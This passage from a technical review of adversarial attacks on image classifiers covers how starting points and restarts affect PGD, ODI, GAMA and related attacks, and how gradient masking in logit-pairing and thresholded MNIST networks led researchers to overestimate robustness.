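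Two such runs end at different values on about 48% of the pixels, and the angle between their perturbations is about 83°. Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern of distinct, widely separated maxima with nearly equal losses. Yet the highest possible average is 0.2, and fewer than one run in 100 million finds an error. The example shows that losses can cluster tightly, and every run can end on the correct side of the decision boundary, even though a much better optimum exists elsewhere. It doesn't show that the trained networks had such hidden maxima, because the pixels interact in a real network.

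Even if all the maxima have similar losses, the small differences between them can decide whether the classifier errs. The results of Mądry and colleagues for their adversarially trained MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, include four white-box PGD attacks that differ only in the number of steps and starting points:

| Accuracy under PGD | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
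| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

At 100 steps, the 19 extra starts lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 percentage points, or 250 of the 10,000 test images. The network's accuracy on unchanged images was 98.8%. One run lowered it by 7 points and 20 runs lowered it by 9.5, so a single run caused about three-quarters of the full drop. On the 250 images that only the extra starts caught, some starting points led to an error and others did not, regardless of how much their losses varied.

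Part of the gain at 40 steps may arise simply because the runs are too short. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01, so 40 steps can't cross a ball 0.6 wide. Restarts compensate by starting some pixels closer to the values they need to reach. One hundred steps are enough to cross the ball, so short runs don't explain the 2.5 points in the second row.

On CIFAR-10, where the losses clustered most tightly, a 20-step attack left accuracy at 45.8%, and other settings did not lower it significantly further. The starting point therefore seems to have mattered less there than on MNIST. Agreement between runs is uninformative about robustness when a model masks its gradients. On the same MNIST network, PGD found no adversarial examples even at an ℓ2 distance of 4.5, while an attack that uses only the predicted label showed that the network was much more fragile.

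*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) gives another reason not to judge robustness by loss values. Durgule trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The study recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps on 3,000 correctly classified images per model, using one random start per image. The adversarially trained models had similar average loss curves even though their robust accuracies differed substantially. The step at which the prediction first changed distinguished the models more clearly. Because the results are averages over images, with one start each, they don't show how the loss on a single image varies between starts. They also cover only one small architecture.

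### Networks on which one start is enough

Theory has identified some networks on which the starting point doesn't matter. The simplest results concern networks with random weights, as they are before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a classifier that outputs the sign of

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_ℓ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x)

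where k is the number of hidden units, ψ is the activation function, the w_ℓ are random Gaussian vectors of length about 1, and each a_ℓ is 1 or −1 at random. The input x has d entries and length √d.

With high probability, f(x) and its gradient both have constant size, however large the input dimension d is. For smooth activations, the curvature of f is about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. A step of length s along the gradient therefore changes f by s‖∇f‖, with an error of at most about s²/(2√d). A step of constant length is enough to change the sign of f, because the curvature hardly matters over such a short distance. For an input with 784 entries, x has length √784 = 28, while the necessary step has a length of order 1.

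In the worked example, a single ReLU unit changes the slope from −0.5 to 2, which creates a second basin. In the random network, each unit contributes only a small part of the output. According to a bound in the proof, the chance that a given ReLU unit switches during a move of length 1 is at most about 13% for 784 inputs. The effects of these switches have random signs and largely cancel, so the gradient keeps nearly the same direction over the whole region the attack needs.

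For smooth activations, the theorem allows any width that grows more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLU networks, the width must be at least of order d log² d and well below exp(d^0.24). If all the theorem's constants were 1, both ReLU conditions could hold only for inputs with more than two million entries, far more than ordinary image classifiers take. In practice, the result seems to hold for much smaller inputs. In experiments with one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, Bubeck and colleagues found that one step of a suitable length changed the sign for all 10,000 samples. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, although they seemed to need larger d and k.

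*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a broader class of activation functions. As the input dimension and the width grow, a gradient step still flips the sign of the network's output with high probability, even though the step's length becomes negligible relative to the input.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove a similar result for random convolutional networks. A single step of constant length changes the prediction with probability at least 95%. For inputs whose entries are mostly not close to zero, the step is of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of that size. The proof requires a constant number of layers, limits on how the layers' widths change, and a smooth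 activation. This excludes ReLU, but they conjecture that the result holds for it too.

Their proof sketch contains a condition that applies beyond random networks. Suppose the output at x is at most a in absolute value, its gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Then the gradient has length at least 2C/3 throughout that region. A search that follows it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least

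(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so the sign changes. The attacker needs no restart, provided that the budget allows a move of this length.

The worked example violates this condition. At the unchanged input, a is 0.7 and C is 0.5, so the gradient would have to stay almost constant out to a distance of 2.8. Instead, it changes by 2.5 at δ = 0.2. The budget is also too small. If the formula for g continued to the left, the search would find an error just beyond −1.4, but the budget stops it at −1. By moving left, it misses the closer error on the right. Results about random networks show that an error lies a short way along the gradient, but they don't cover budgets smaller than that distance, and adversarial training aims to produce networks for which the budget is smaller.

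*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) analyses the projected search from a random starting point in an ℓ2 ball. The networks have one hidden layer with random weights and the softplus activation, log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of ReLU. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the label. If the step size η is small enough, the search ends within a distance of order √η of a local maximum after on the order of 1/η² steps.

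The proof first shows that the gradient doesn't vanish inside the ball, so the search reaches the surface. A point on the surface is stationary when the gradient is parallel to δ, since moving along the surface then gains nothing. Deng and colleagues show that none of these points are saddle points, which are maxima in some directions and minima in others, and that the search doesn't get stuck near the points of lowest loss.

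A local maximum still need not be the global one, and Deng and colleagues need an even smaller ball to ensure that it is. At a local maximum on the surface, δ points in the direction of the loss gradient. If the gradient has almost the same direction everywhere in the ball, only one point on the surface can satisfy this, and that point is the global maximum. Every random start then leads to it. When they made the inputs larger in two-dimensional simulations, the ball grew in proportion and many local maxima appeared.

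The analysis assumes that the network's error on the example stays away from zero throughout the ball, and that the number of hidden units is at least of order d^2.5. For a 784-pixel image, that is about 17 million units if the constant is 1. It also assumes random weights, which the network has only before training. In experiments with a convolutional network on MNIST, Deng and colleagues started searches near the points of lowest loss. After a few epochs of adversarial training, the searches still escaped easily, but after many epochs they took much longer to escape. This agrees with Bubeck and colleagues, who say that adversarially trained networks can resist one-step attacks but still fall to attacks with several steps, and who call a theoretical explanation of this an open challenge.

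### Recent evidence of many optima

Several recent studies offer evidence that trained networks have many different adversarial perturbations for the same image, but they don't all show that gradient searches have many local optima. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) ran a random local search on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. This black-box attack uses only the output probabilities and computes no gradients. Every run starts from the original image. The search brightens randomly chosen pixels one at a time, keeping each change that doesn't lower the objective, until the classifier makes an error. It then shrinks each change in turn as far as possible while preserving the error.

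Zarzecki and Arabas repeated this with many random seeds per image (the paper gives both 100 and 1,000). Different seeds changed different pixels and often reached different objective values, so they conclude that the problem has many local optima. This doesn't follow, because the same method gives different results even on a linear classifier. Suppose such a classifier errs when the changes to two pixels add up to more than 1. One run might end near (0.7, 0.3) and another near (0.4, 0.6), and the method can't shrink either change without losing the error. The closest boundary point in ℓ2 is (0.5, 0.5), and a gradient search for the smallest change would have no other local minimum. All runs also start from the same point, so the experiment measures the effect of pixel order rather than that of the starting point.

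In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from images of uniform random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned a chosen class a probability above 90%. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, by a measure based on how evenly their variance is spread. Natural images of a single class varied across about 10.

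These searches covered the whole range of possible images rather than a small ball around one photograph. They stopped at a confidence threshold, so their end points need not be local maxima and could all belong to one connected region. Uniform noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and a search that moves only a short distance preserves most of that variation. The result is therefore better evidence that an undefended network has confident errors close to almost any starting point. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the dimension was lower when robust accuracy was higher.

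This is consistent with how quickly PGD succeeds on undefended networks. In tests by Doldo and colleagues on an undefended ImageNet classifier with ε = 4/255, PGD needed a median of only three steps to cause an error. Most of the successful attacks on defended models were also quick, but some took thousands of steps.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the starting point still matters. It tests vision transformers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its main experiments average the success rate of PGD over several runs. A further test ran PGD from three random starting points for each input and kept the best result. The success rate rose on all four datasets, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. The best of three runs can only exceed the average if the starting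 point changes the result on some inputs.

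## Choosing starting points and spending restarts

Every new starting point costs another run, so an attacker has to decide where to start and how many gradient evaluations to spend on each attempt. The cheapest choice is the unchanged input, which needs no random numbers and gives the same result every time. For some losses, though, a search from there never moves. Suppose the attacker wants to push the model's probabilities p as far as possible from their clean values and maximises ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖². If J is the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities in the pixels, the gradient is

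2Jᵀ(p(x + δ) − p(x))

The gradient is zero at δ = 0, where the loss has its minimum, so PGD does not move from there. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, has the same problem. Adding a little random noise to the starting point is enough to get PGD moving with either loss.

### Clean, uniform and corner starts

The default is a uniform random start, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount between −ε and ε. Durgule, for example, evaluates robustness with 20 steps of PGD from three such starts and keeps the worst result for each input.

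A random start doesn't always help. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones and tested them on seven datasets, including malware and network traffic. One part was a single random perturbation before the first step, which they call "Random-Restart" although it involves no repeated runs. On ordinary models, attacks with the random start did better in 51 of 83 statistically significant comparisons. On adversarially trained models, attacks that used FAB's update rule did better without it in 92% of paired comparisons. A random start is a poor choice under an ℓ0 budget because the noise changes nearly every pixel and uses up most of the budget before the search begins.

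The search can also start from a random corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where every pixel differs from the clean image by exactly ε or −ε. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) argues that gradients are more reliable farther from the clean image. A corner is about 1.7 times as far away in ℓ2 as a typical uniform start. In the ReLU example of the previous section, a small-step search succeeds from the right corner and fails from the left one, so corner starts work 50% of the time, compared with 40% for uniform starts.

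### Starting a minimum-norm attack again

C&W is a minimum-norm attack, so it has no fixed ball to sample from. It draws new starting points uniformly from a ball around the original image whose radius r is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. For a 784-pixel image, half of the points are more than 0.999r from the centre, so C&W in effect restarts in a random direction at roughly the best known distance. It must find a first adversarial example before it can set r.

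Croce and Hein start FAB's first run from the clean image and later runs from random points on a sphere around it. The sphere's radius is half the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, or half a threshold supplied by the attacker if FAB hasn't found one yet. In the ReLU example, if the threshold is 1 and valid inputs range from −1 to 1, the first run moves left and fails. The next run starts at −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, and from 0.5 it finds the true minimum distance of 0.6.

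Croce and Hein also measured the effect of more restarts on the six networks from their comparison with C&W. Going from 10 runs to 100 took ten times as long and lowered average robust accuracy from 46.18% to 45.47% for ℓ∞, from 36.41% to 35.57% for ℓ2 and from 33.26% to 29.46% for ℓ1. The drop was clearly larger for ℓ1 than for the other two norms.

### Output-diversified initialisation

Starting points that differ in their pixels can look nearly identical to the classifier, especially if adversarial training has taught it to ignore small changes. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, therefore spread the starting points out in the logits. Their method, ODI, picks a uniform random point x₀ in the ball and a vector w with one random entry between −1 and 1 for each class. It then takes a few steps that push the logits Z in the direction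 w:

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + η · sign(∇ₓ(w · Z(x_k))))

Here P projects back onto the ball. Two steps of size η = ε are normally enough, and the ordinary attack then starts from the resulting point with its own loss. Each restart draws a new w.

Tashiro and colleagues compared ten starts per image on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using an adversarially trained network:

| Average over pairs of runs | Uniform starts | ODI starts |
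|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance between starting images | 1.42 | 2.18 |
| Distance between their logits | 0.38 | 6.41 |
| Cosine similarity of their gradients | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Distance between final logits, after PGD | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Cosine similarity of final gradients | 0.94 | 0.88 |

With uniform starts, the gradients already point in almost the same direction before the first step. ODI's starts are distinctive for their distance in logits, which is 17 times that of uniform starts. PGD then removes most of this variety, but the end points still differ about twice as much as with uniform starts. ODI's starts are also farther apart in pixels, but this is unremarkable, since two random corners of this ball would be about 2.46 apart.

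The gain in attack strength varies a lot between defences. These are robust accuracies in per cent for six published CIFAR-10 defences, with 20 steps of PGD on the margin loss in each run:

| Defence | One uniform start | 20 uniform starts | 20 ODI starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 62.63 | 61.93 | 57.43 |
| Robust self-training | 61.17 | 60.77 | 59.93 |
| Feature scattering | 59.69 | 56.49 | 39.52 |
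| Metric learning | 50.57 | 49.91 | 47.64 |
| Free adversarial training | 47.19 | 46.39 | 44.20 |
| YOPO | 47.70 | 47.07 | 45.09 |

Nineteen more uniform starts lowered accuracy by 0.4–3.2 points. Replacing the uniform starts with ODI lowered it by a further 0.8–17 points and took only 10% more computation, because each run had 22 steps instead of 20. The 17-point drop was on feature scattering, and on the other five defences ODI lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points.

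ODI is a poor choice for an attacker who can make only one run. Its first run was weaker than one from a uniform start, presumably because a random w is as likely to raise the true class's logit as to lower it, but ODI overtook uniform starts after a few restarts. It also depends on useful gradients. With C&W and ten restarts, ODI reduced the mean ℓ2 distance for targeted attacks on a defended ImageNet network by 17%, from 6.72 to 5.57. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where Tashiro and colleagues suspect gradient masking, it increased the distance from 2.96 to 3.40.

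### One run for each wrong class

The attacker can give each restart its own target class instead of a random direction. The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues cycles through the wrong classes and maximises Z_t − Z_y, the target's logit minus the true class's. In the three-class example, the run that targets class B succeeds from every starting point, so one pass through the wrong classes replaces an unknown number of random restarts.

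Tashiro and colleagues cite results for this targeted attack and for tuned PGD with random restarts. Each used 1,000 steps per run, with 180 runs on CIFAR-10 and 1,800 on MNIST. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the targeted runs left an accuracy of 44.03% and the random ones 44.51%. On their MNIST network, the order was reversed, with 88.36% for the targeted runs and 88.21% for the random ones. AutoAttack's developers had also found targeted runs less useful on MNIST. Targeting keeps an attack from failing because it chose the wrong rival class, but a search aimed at the right class can still get stuck.

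The number of runs grows with the number of classes. Targeting every wrong class on ImageNet takes 999 runs per image, so attackers usually target only the classes with the highest scores on the clean image. They then miss errors that can be found only by targeting a lower-ranked class.

### A guide that fades out

Sriramanan and colleagues try to get a similar effect from a single run. Their guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) starts from a random corner and maximises

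max_{j≠y} p_j(x + δ) − p_y(x + δ) + λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²

The last term is the guide, whose weight λ falls from 50 to 0 over the first 25 steps of a 100-step attack on CIFAR-10, so the last 75 steps use only the margin term. The guide's gradient weights the gradient of each class's probability by 2λ(p_j(x + δ) − p_j(x)). At λ = 50, a class whose probability has risen by 0.02 gets a weight of 2, twice what the margin term gives the strongest rival class. The guide therefore reinforces changes in probability that have already begun, much like momentum.

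GAMA's guide term can also reinforce a bad start. In the three-class example, a GAMA run that starts at δ = 1 stays there, because moving left would bring the probabilities closer to their clean values. GAMA also works with probabilities, which saturate on very confident models. The formula compares p(x + δ) with the clean prediction, but the printed pseudocode compares it with the prediction at the noisy starting point, so in that version the guide contributes nothing to the first step.

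On ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, one 100-step GAMA run lowered accuracy by 0.75 to 2.79 points more than five 100-step APGD runs on the DLR loss. Four more GAMA runs lowered it by another 0.2 points on average. Using the five runs to target the five highest-scoring wrong classes, with the same guide, lowered accuracy by 0.23 points more than five random restarts. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack with five targets was about as strong as five GAMA runs, so the guide saves computation but adds little when the attacker has enough computation to try several targets. GAMA's own developers reported these results.

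### Starting from what is already known

Adaptive Auto Attack (A3, 2022) begins with random ODI directions, records which ones led to errors, and favours similar directions in later restarts. This should help when many images share a weakness, but it could steer the search badly on images that need a different direction. (Sheatsley and colleagues use the same abbreviation for another method, which searches for the best combination of attack and loss.) Some fast training methods reuse information more simply, by storing each image's perturbation and starting from it in the next epoch, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes.

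A network's last layer can also suggest a starting point. It is linear in the features v that the earlier layers compute, so the distance from v to the boundary between the true class y and class k has an exact formula:

(Z_y − Z_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖₂

where w_y and w_k are the two classes' weight vectors in that layer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack*, spend the first few steps of each run reducing this distance for the nearest class. They count those steps as part of the budget, so their comparisons are at equal cost. With four runs of 25 steps, accuracy fell from 62.59% to 60.61% on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises changes in the predicted probabilities.

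That baseline looks too weak to support the claim. Sriramanan and colleagues' PGD reduced a TRADES network of the same architecture to 55.60% accuracy with a single 100-step run. The extra steps also descend on a rescaled margin, so the change of loss may explain part of the gain. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to FAB, a stronger baseline, it gained at most 0.3 points on every CIFAR-10 network except the ResNet-18 models, the shallowest they tested.

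Brendel and colleagues' attack starts far from the clean image, at a point the classifier already gets wrong, such as an image of another class. It moves towards the clean image until it reaches the decision boundary, then follows the boundary closer to the clean image, using the gradient to estimate the boundary's direction. A flat loss around the clean image can't stop this search at the outset, because the search doesn't start there. FAB searches in a similar way after it finds its first adversarial example.

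A boundary search can still end at a local minimum. Suppose the input in the three-class example could change by up to 2 in either direction. Starting from δ = 2, where the model predicts class A, the search moves inwards and stops at 1.25. The closest error is at −0.75, in the opposite direction. Starting from examples of several classes reduces this risk.

### More steps or more restarts

Suppose a run of T steps succeeds with probability p(T). An attacker who repeats full runs from independent starts needs 1/p(T) runs on average, or T/p(T) gradient evaluations. The best run length minimizes T/p(T).

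The ReLU example shows why there is no universal answer. These are the average costs of a success for uniform starts and steps of 0.1, first for one pixel and then for ten independent pixels that must all be between 0.6 and 0.9 at once:

| Steps per run | Cost with one pixel | Cost with ten pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,050,000 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 339,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 38,000 |
| 20 | 50 | 191,000 |

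With one pixel, a random start often lands close to an error, so very short runs are best. With ten, some pixels almost always start far from the values that produce an error, so a run has to be long enough to move them all. After four steps, every pixel in the right basin has reached its optimum, and further steps don't help.

Results on the TRADES network, whose training code comes with a public leaderboard of attacks, show a similar pattern. The rows for tuned PGD, MultiTargeted and ODI come from Tashiro and colleagues' comparison, and the others from Sriramanan and colleagues:

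| Attack | Steps × runs | Total steps | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 10 × 1 | 10 | 56.70 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 20 × 1 | 20 | 55.79 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 10 × 5 | 50 | 56.31 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 × 1 | 100 | 55.61 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 500 × 1 | 500 | 55.56 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 × 5 | 500 | 55.27 |
| PGD, margin loss | 100 × 1 | 100 | 54.19 |
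| PGD, margin loss | 100 × 5 | 500 | 54.07 |
| GAMA | 100 × 1 | 100 | 53.29 |
| ODI | 22 × 20 | 440 | 53.26 |
| GAMA | 100 × 5 | 500 | 53.17 |
| GAMA, several targets | 100 × 20 | 2,000 | 53.01 |
| ODI, tuned | 160 × 20 | 3,200 | 53.01 |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 53.07 |
| PGD, tuned | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 53.70 |

With cross-entropy, a single run of 20 steps did better than five runs of 10, although it used less than half as many steps in total. Beyond 20 steps, longer runs hardly helped. At a total of 500 steps, five runs of 100 broke 29 more of the 10,000 test images than one run of 500. The step sizes may have differed between these tests, so small gaps like this are only a rough guide.

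The choice of loss and starting points mattered much more than the split between steps and runs. Changing to the margin loss gained 1.4 points without extra computation. One GAMA run, or 20 short ODI runs, did better than 180,000 steps of tuned PGD with random restarts. It makes sense to choose the loss first, then lengthen a single run until the model's accuracy stops falling. The remaining computation can go to restarts that differ in target class or logit direction.

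Attacking Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network takes a far larger budget. Its accuracy under ODI was 90.06% with 840 steps per image and 88.13% with tuning and just over a million steps. Tuned PGD lowered accuracy to 88.21% with 1.8 million steps, which left eight more images correctly classified than tuned ODI did. Both tuned attacks also used Adam and a decreasing step size, so the extra restarts don't explain the whole improvement. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, tuning and extra steps lowered accuracy under ODI by just 0.33 points.

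Recent evaluations often cut the number of steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces AutoAttack's runs from 100 steps to 40, on the grounds that vulnerable images usually fall early and more steps add little on robust ones. The TRADES results support this on average, since going from 20 to 100 steps gained only 0.18 points, but we can learn little from that average about the few images that need long runs. The study also attacks only 2,500 of the CIFAR test images, a quarter of the set. At an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about one percentage point, which is likely larger than the error from using shorter runs.

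### Dropping broken inputs and plotting the rest

One adversarial perturbation is enough to count an image as broken, so a fixed-budget attack doesn't need to attack that image again:

1. List the images that the model classifies correctly.
2. Run the attack on the whole list from new starting points, and stop work on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it.
3. Check each saved perturbation with a separate forward pass, including its size.
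4. Remove the broken images and record the share of the full test set that remains.
5. Return to line 2 until the budget runs out.

The TRADES network classifies 84.92% of the 10,000 clean images correctly, and 55.61% are still classified correctly after the first 100-step run. If each run attacks only the images that remain, five runs require at most about 30,700 single-image attacks instead of 50,000. The saving is larger on weaker models. Croce and Hein point out that an image broken at a small ε is also broken at every larger one, so PGD can skip that image at the larger budgets. A minimum-norm attack should keep restarting after a success, because a later run may find a closer example. It can stop early only if the attacker cares about particular budgets and the example is already within the smallest.

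The recorded shares give a curve of robust accuracy against restarts. When runs differ in length, total gradient evaluations make a fairer horizontal axis, since ODI's extra steps and FAB's additional forward passes are not free. The curve can never rise, but its shape depends on the luck of the early starts. To measure that luck, the attacker has to run every start on every image, without dropping any. If an image fell in s of M runs, the chance that it survives R of them chosen at random is

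C(M − s, R) / C(M, R)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An image that fell in two of ten runs survives five of them with probability 56/252, or 22%. Averaging these probabilities over all test images, and counting clean errors as zero, gives the expected accuracy after R runs.

Tashiro and colleagues similarly used resampling to compute 95% intervals. They ran tuned ODI 3,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on CIFAR-10, then repeatedly drew 1,000 of the MNIST runs and 20 of the CIFAR-10 runs. The intervals narrowed as the number of restarts grew, and ODI consistently beat the previous best attack at the largest number of restarts on each curve.

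The same records help to decide when to stop. After R runs, the number of images that exactly one run broke, divided by R, estimates how many new images the next run will break. This estimate tends to be slightly high. If 30 images were broken exactly once in 20 runs, one more run should break about 1.5 new ones. The estimate applies only to further runs of the same attack, and images that the attack can't break from any starting point are never counted. Comparing models may take fewer runs than measuring a model's success rate, since extra starts can raise success rates without changing the models' order, as in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*.

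## Telling a robust model from a failed search

Researchers have mistaken a failed search for a robust model when evaluating several published defences. Later attacks on those defences show which checks would have revealed the mistake.

### Logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained classifiers to give similar logits to pairs of images. Their main method, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), computes an adversarial version x′ of each training image x and adds a penalty to the usual adversarial training loss:

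λ‖Z(x) − Z(x′)‖₂²

Two versions take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing (CLP) applies the penalty to random pairs of unmodified images, which usually belong to different classes, and logit squeezing (LSQ) penalises large logits. To the researchers' surprise, CLP led to high accuracy under attack on MNIST and on a set of house-number photographs.

Adversarial Logit Pairing reported that on ImageNet, with targeted attacks and ε = 16/255, the ALP network still classified 27.9% of images correctly under the strongest attack tested, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. But none of the attacks took more than 10 steps or used steps larger than 2/255. They could therefore move a pixel by at most 20/255, which is too little to cross the ball between opposite faces, 32/255 apart.

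Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ALP network that Kannan and colleagues had released. With its accompanying evaluation code, they first found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. The network classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Around some test images, the loss surface was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. PGD needed more steps to succeed against the ALP network than against an ordinary one, but it succeeded almost as often.

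The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from attacks on different networks. Kannan and colleagues' paper describes an Inception network, whereas Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. Kannan and colleagues privately acknowledged the 0.6% result but said that the figures in their own paper came from other, unreleased models.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, did run weak and strong attacks on the same networks. They trained most of these themselves, because Kannan and colleagues had released no CLP or LSQ models, and tested each on 1,000 images. These are the accuracies in per cent:

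| Network | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CLP | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, LSQ | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.6 | 93.1 | 88.2 |
| MNIST, adversarial training with ALP | 97.2 | 95.3 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LSQ | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 18.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with ALP | 21.8 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
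| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP model | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |

On MNIST, the default was 40 steps of size ε/30. After a grid search, Mosbach and colleagues used 200 steps of size about 2ε/3, first from one starting point and then from 10,000. On the other two datasets, they raised the number of steps from 10 to 400, doubled the step size, and used up to 100 starting points.

Longer runs and more restarts both lowered accuracy, but their relative effects depended on the network. For LSQ on MNIST, the tuned settings lowered accuracy by 31.6 points and the restarts by another 34. For the released ALP model, the tuned settings accounted for 21.8 points of the drop and the restarts for 6.4.

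Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss in two random directions and found many local maxima on the logit-pairing networks. They also ran PGD on the CLP network from 10,000 starting points per image and recorded the final loss. On some images, PGD reached a loss high enough to guarantee an error (above 2.30) only from certain starting points. The gradients on these networks were usable, but they led most runs to a lower local maximum.

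The benefit of combining ALP with adversarial training is less clear. When half of the training images were adversarial, as in the table, ALP raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. When all of them were, the networks with ALP did slightly worse than those without it, at 85.7% compared with 88.0% on MNIST and 6.4% compared with 6.7% on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the gains reflect real robustness or a distorted loss surface.

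### A network with no gradient to follow

Restarts eventually broke the logit-squeezing networks but did little against the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In an early version of their paper, they reported that this network also keeps quite good accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of size 4.5, though they noted that changes this large could confuse a person. In later versions, they corrected the claim and said that PGD overestimates the network's ℓ2 robustness.

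Attacks that don't use gradients exposed the problem. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used several decision-based attacks, which need only the network's predicted label. One of them, the Pointwise Attack, adds salt-and-pepper noise until the network makes an error, then resets the changed pixels one at a time for as long as the error remains. Schott and colleagues found ℓ2 and ℓ0 perturbations that fooled the Mądry network and were as small as those that fool undefended networks.

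*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a similar contrast. The gradient-based attacks it compared all suggested that the network was highly robust, but its own randomised attack found the network only slightly less vulnerable than a plain network. Schott and colleagues had taken the best of 11 attacks on each image, and accuracy fell no lower than 35% for ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.5, so even a varied set of attacks can overestimate robustness.

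The cause is in the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters compute max(0, αx − β) for each pixel x, so they output zero for any pixel below a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain how this can make an ℓ2 attack fail.

Suppose a unit computes max(0, x − 0.3) and its pixel is black, so x = 0. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can't raise the pixel above the threshold, so no allowed change to the pixel affects the unit's output, and this robustness is real. An ℓ2 budget of 2 allows the attacker to turn four black pixels completely white. But the unit's slope is zero until x passes 0.3, so the gradient doesn't show that brightening the pixel would have an effect. In Tramèr and Boneh's plots, the loss looks like a step function.

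Tramèr and Boneh trained their own network in the same way and attacked it with 100-step PGD from 40 starting points. Its accuracy under gradient attacks stayed high. When they counted every attack, including the decision-based ones, it classified only 11.3% of images correctly at an ℓ2 budget of 2, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network.

The size of a random perturbation helps explain why the restarts failed. A perturbation of length 2 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by about 2/28, or 0.07. That is well below the threshold, so the search still begins where the slope is zero. Salt-and-pepper noise avoids this because it turns individual pixels fully black or white.

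Training against more kinds of attack didn't solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient attacks together, and these networks learned the same thresholds. The networks resisted ℓ∞ attacks but only appeared to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Gradient-free attacks reduced their accuracy to about 50%.

Counting such filters isn't a reliable test for gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found no consistent relation between the number of filters and masking, and a model with more of them could do better against decision-based attacks.

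### Separating the causes

PGD failed on both the logit-pairing networks and Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, but an attacker has to respond to them differently. When a search has reached a true local optimum, more steps don't help, so the attacker needs a new starting point, target class or loss.

When the gradient vanishes, the search has no direction to follow. If this happens because the model is very confident, computing the loss on the logits restores the gradient. In a network with thresholds, the zero slope is in the network itself, so the attacker needs starting points beyond the threshold or an attack that doesn't use gradients.

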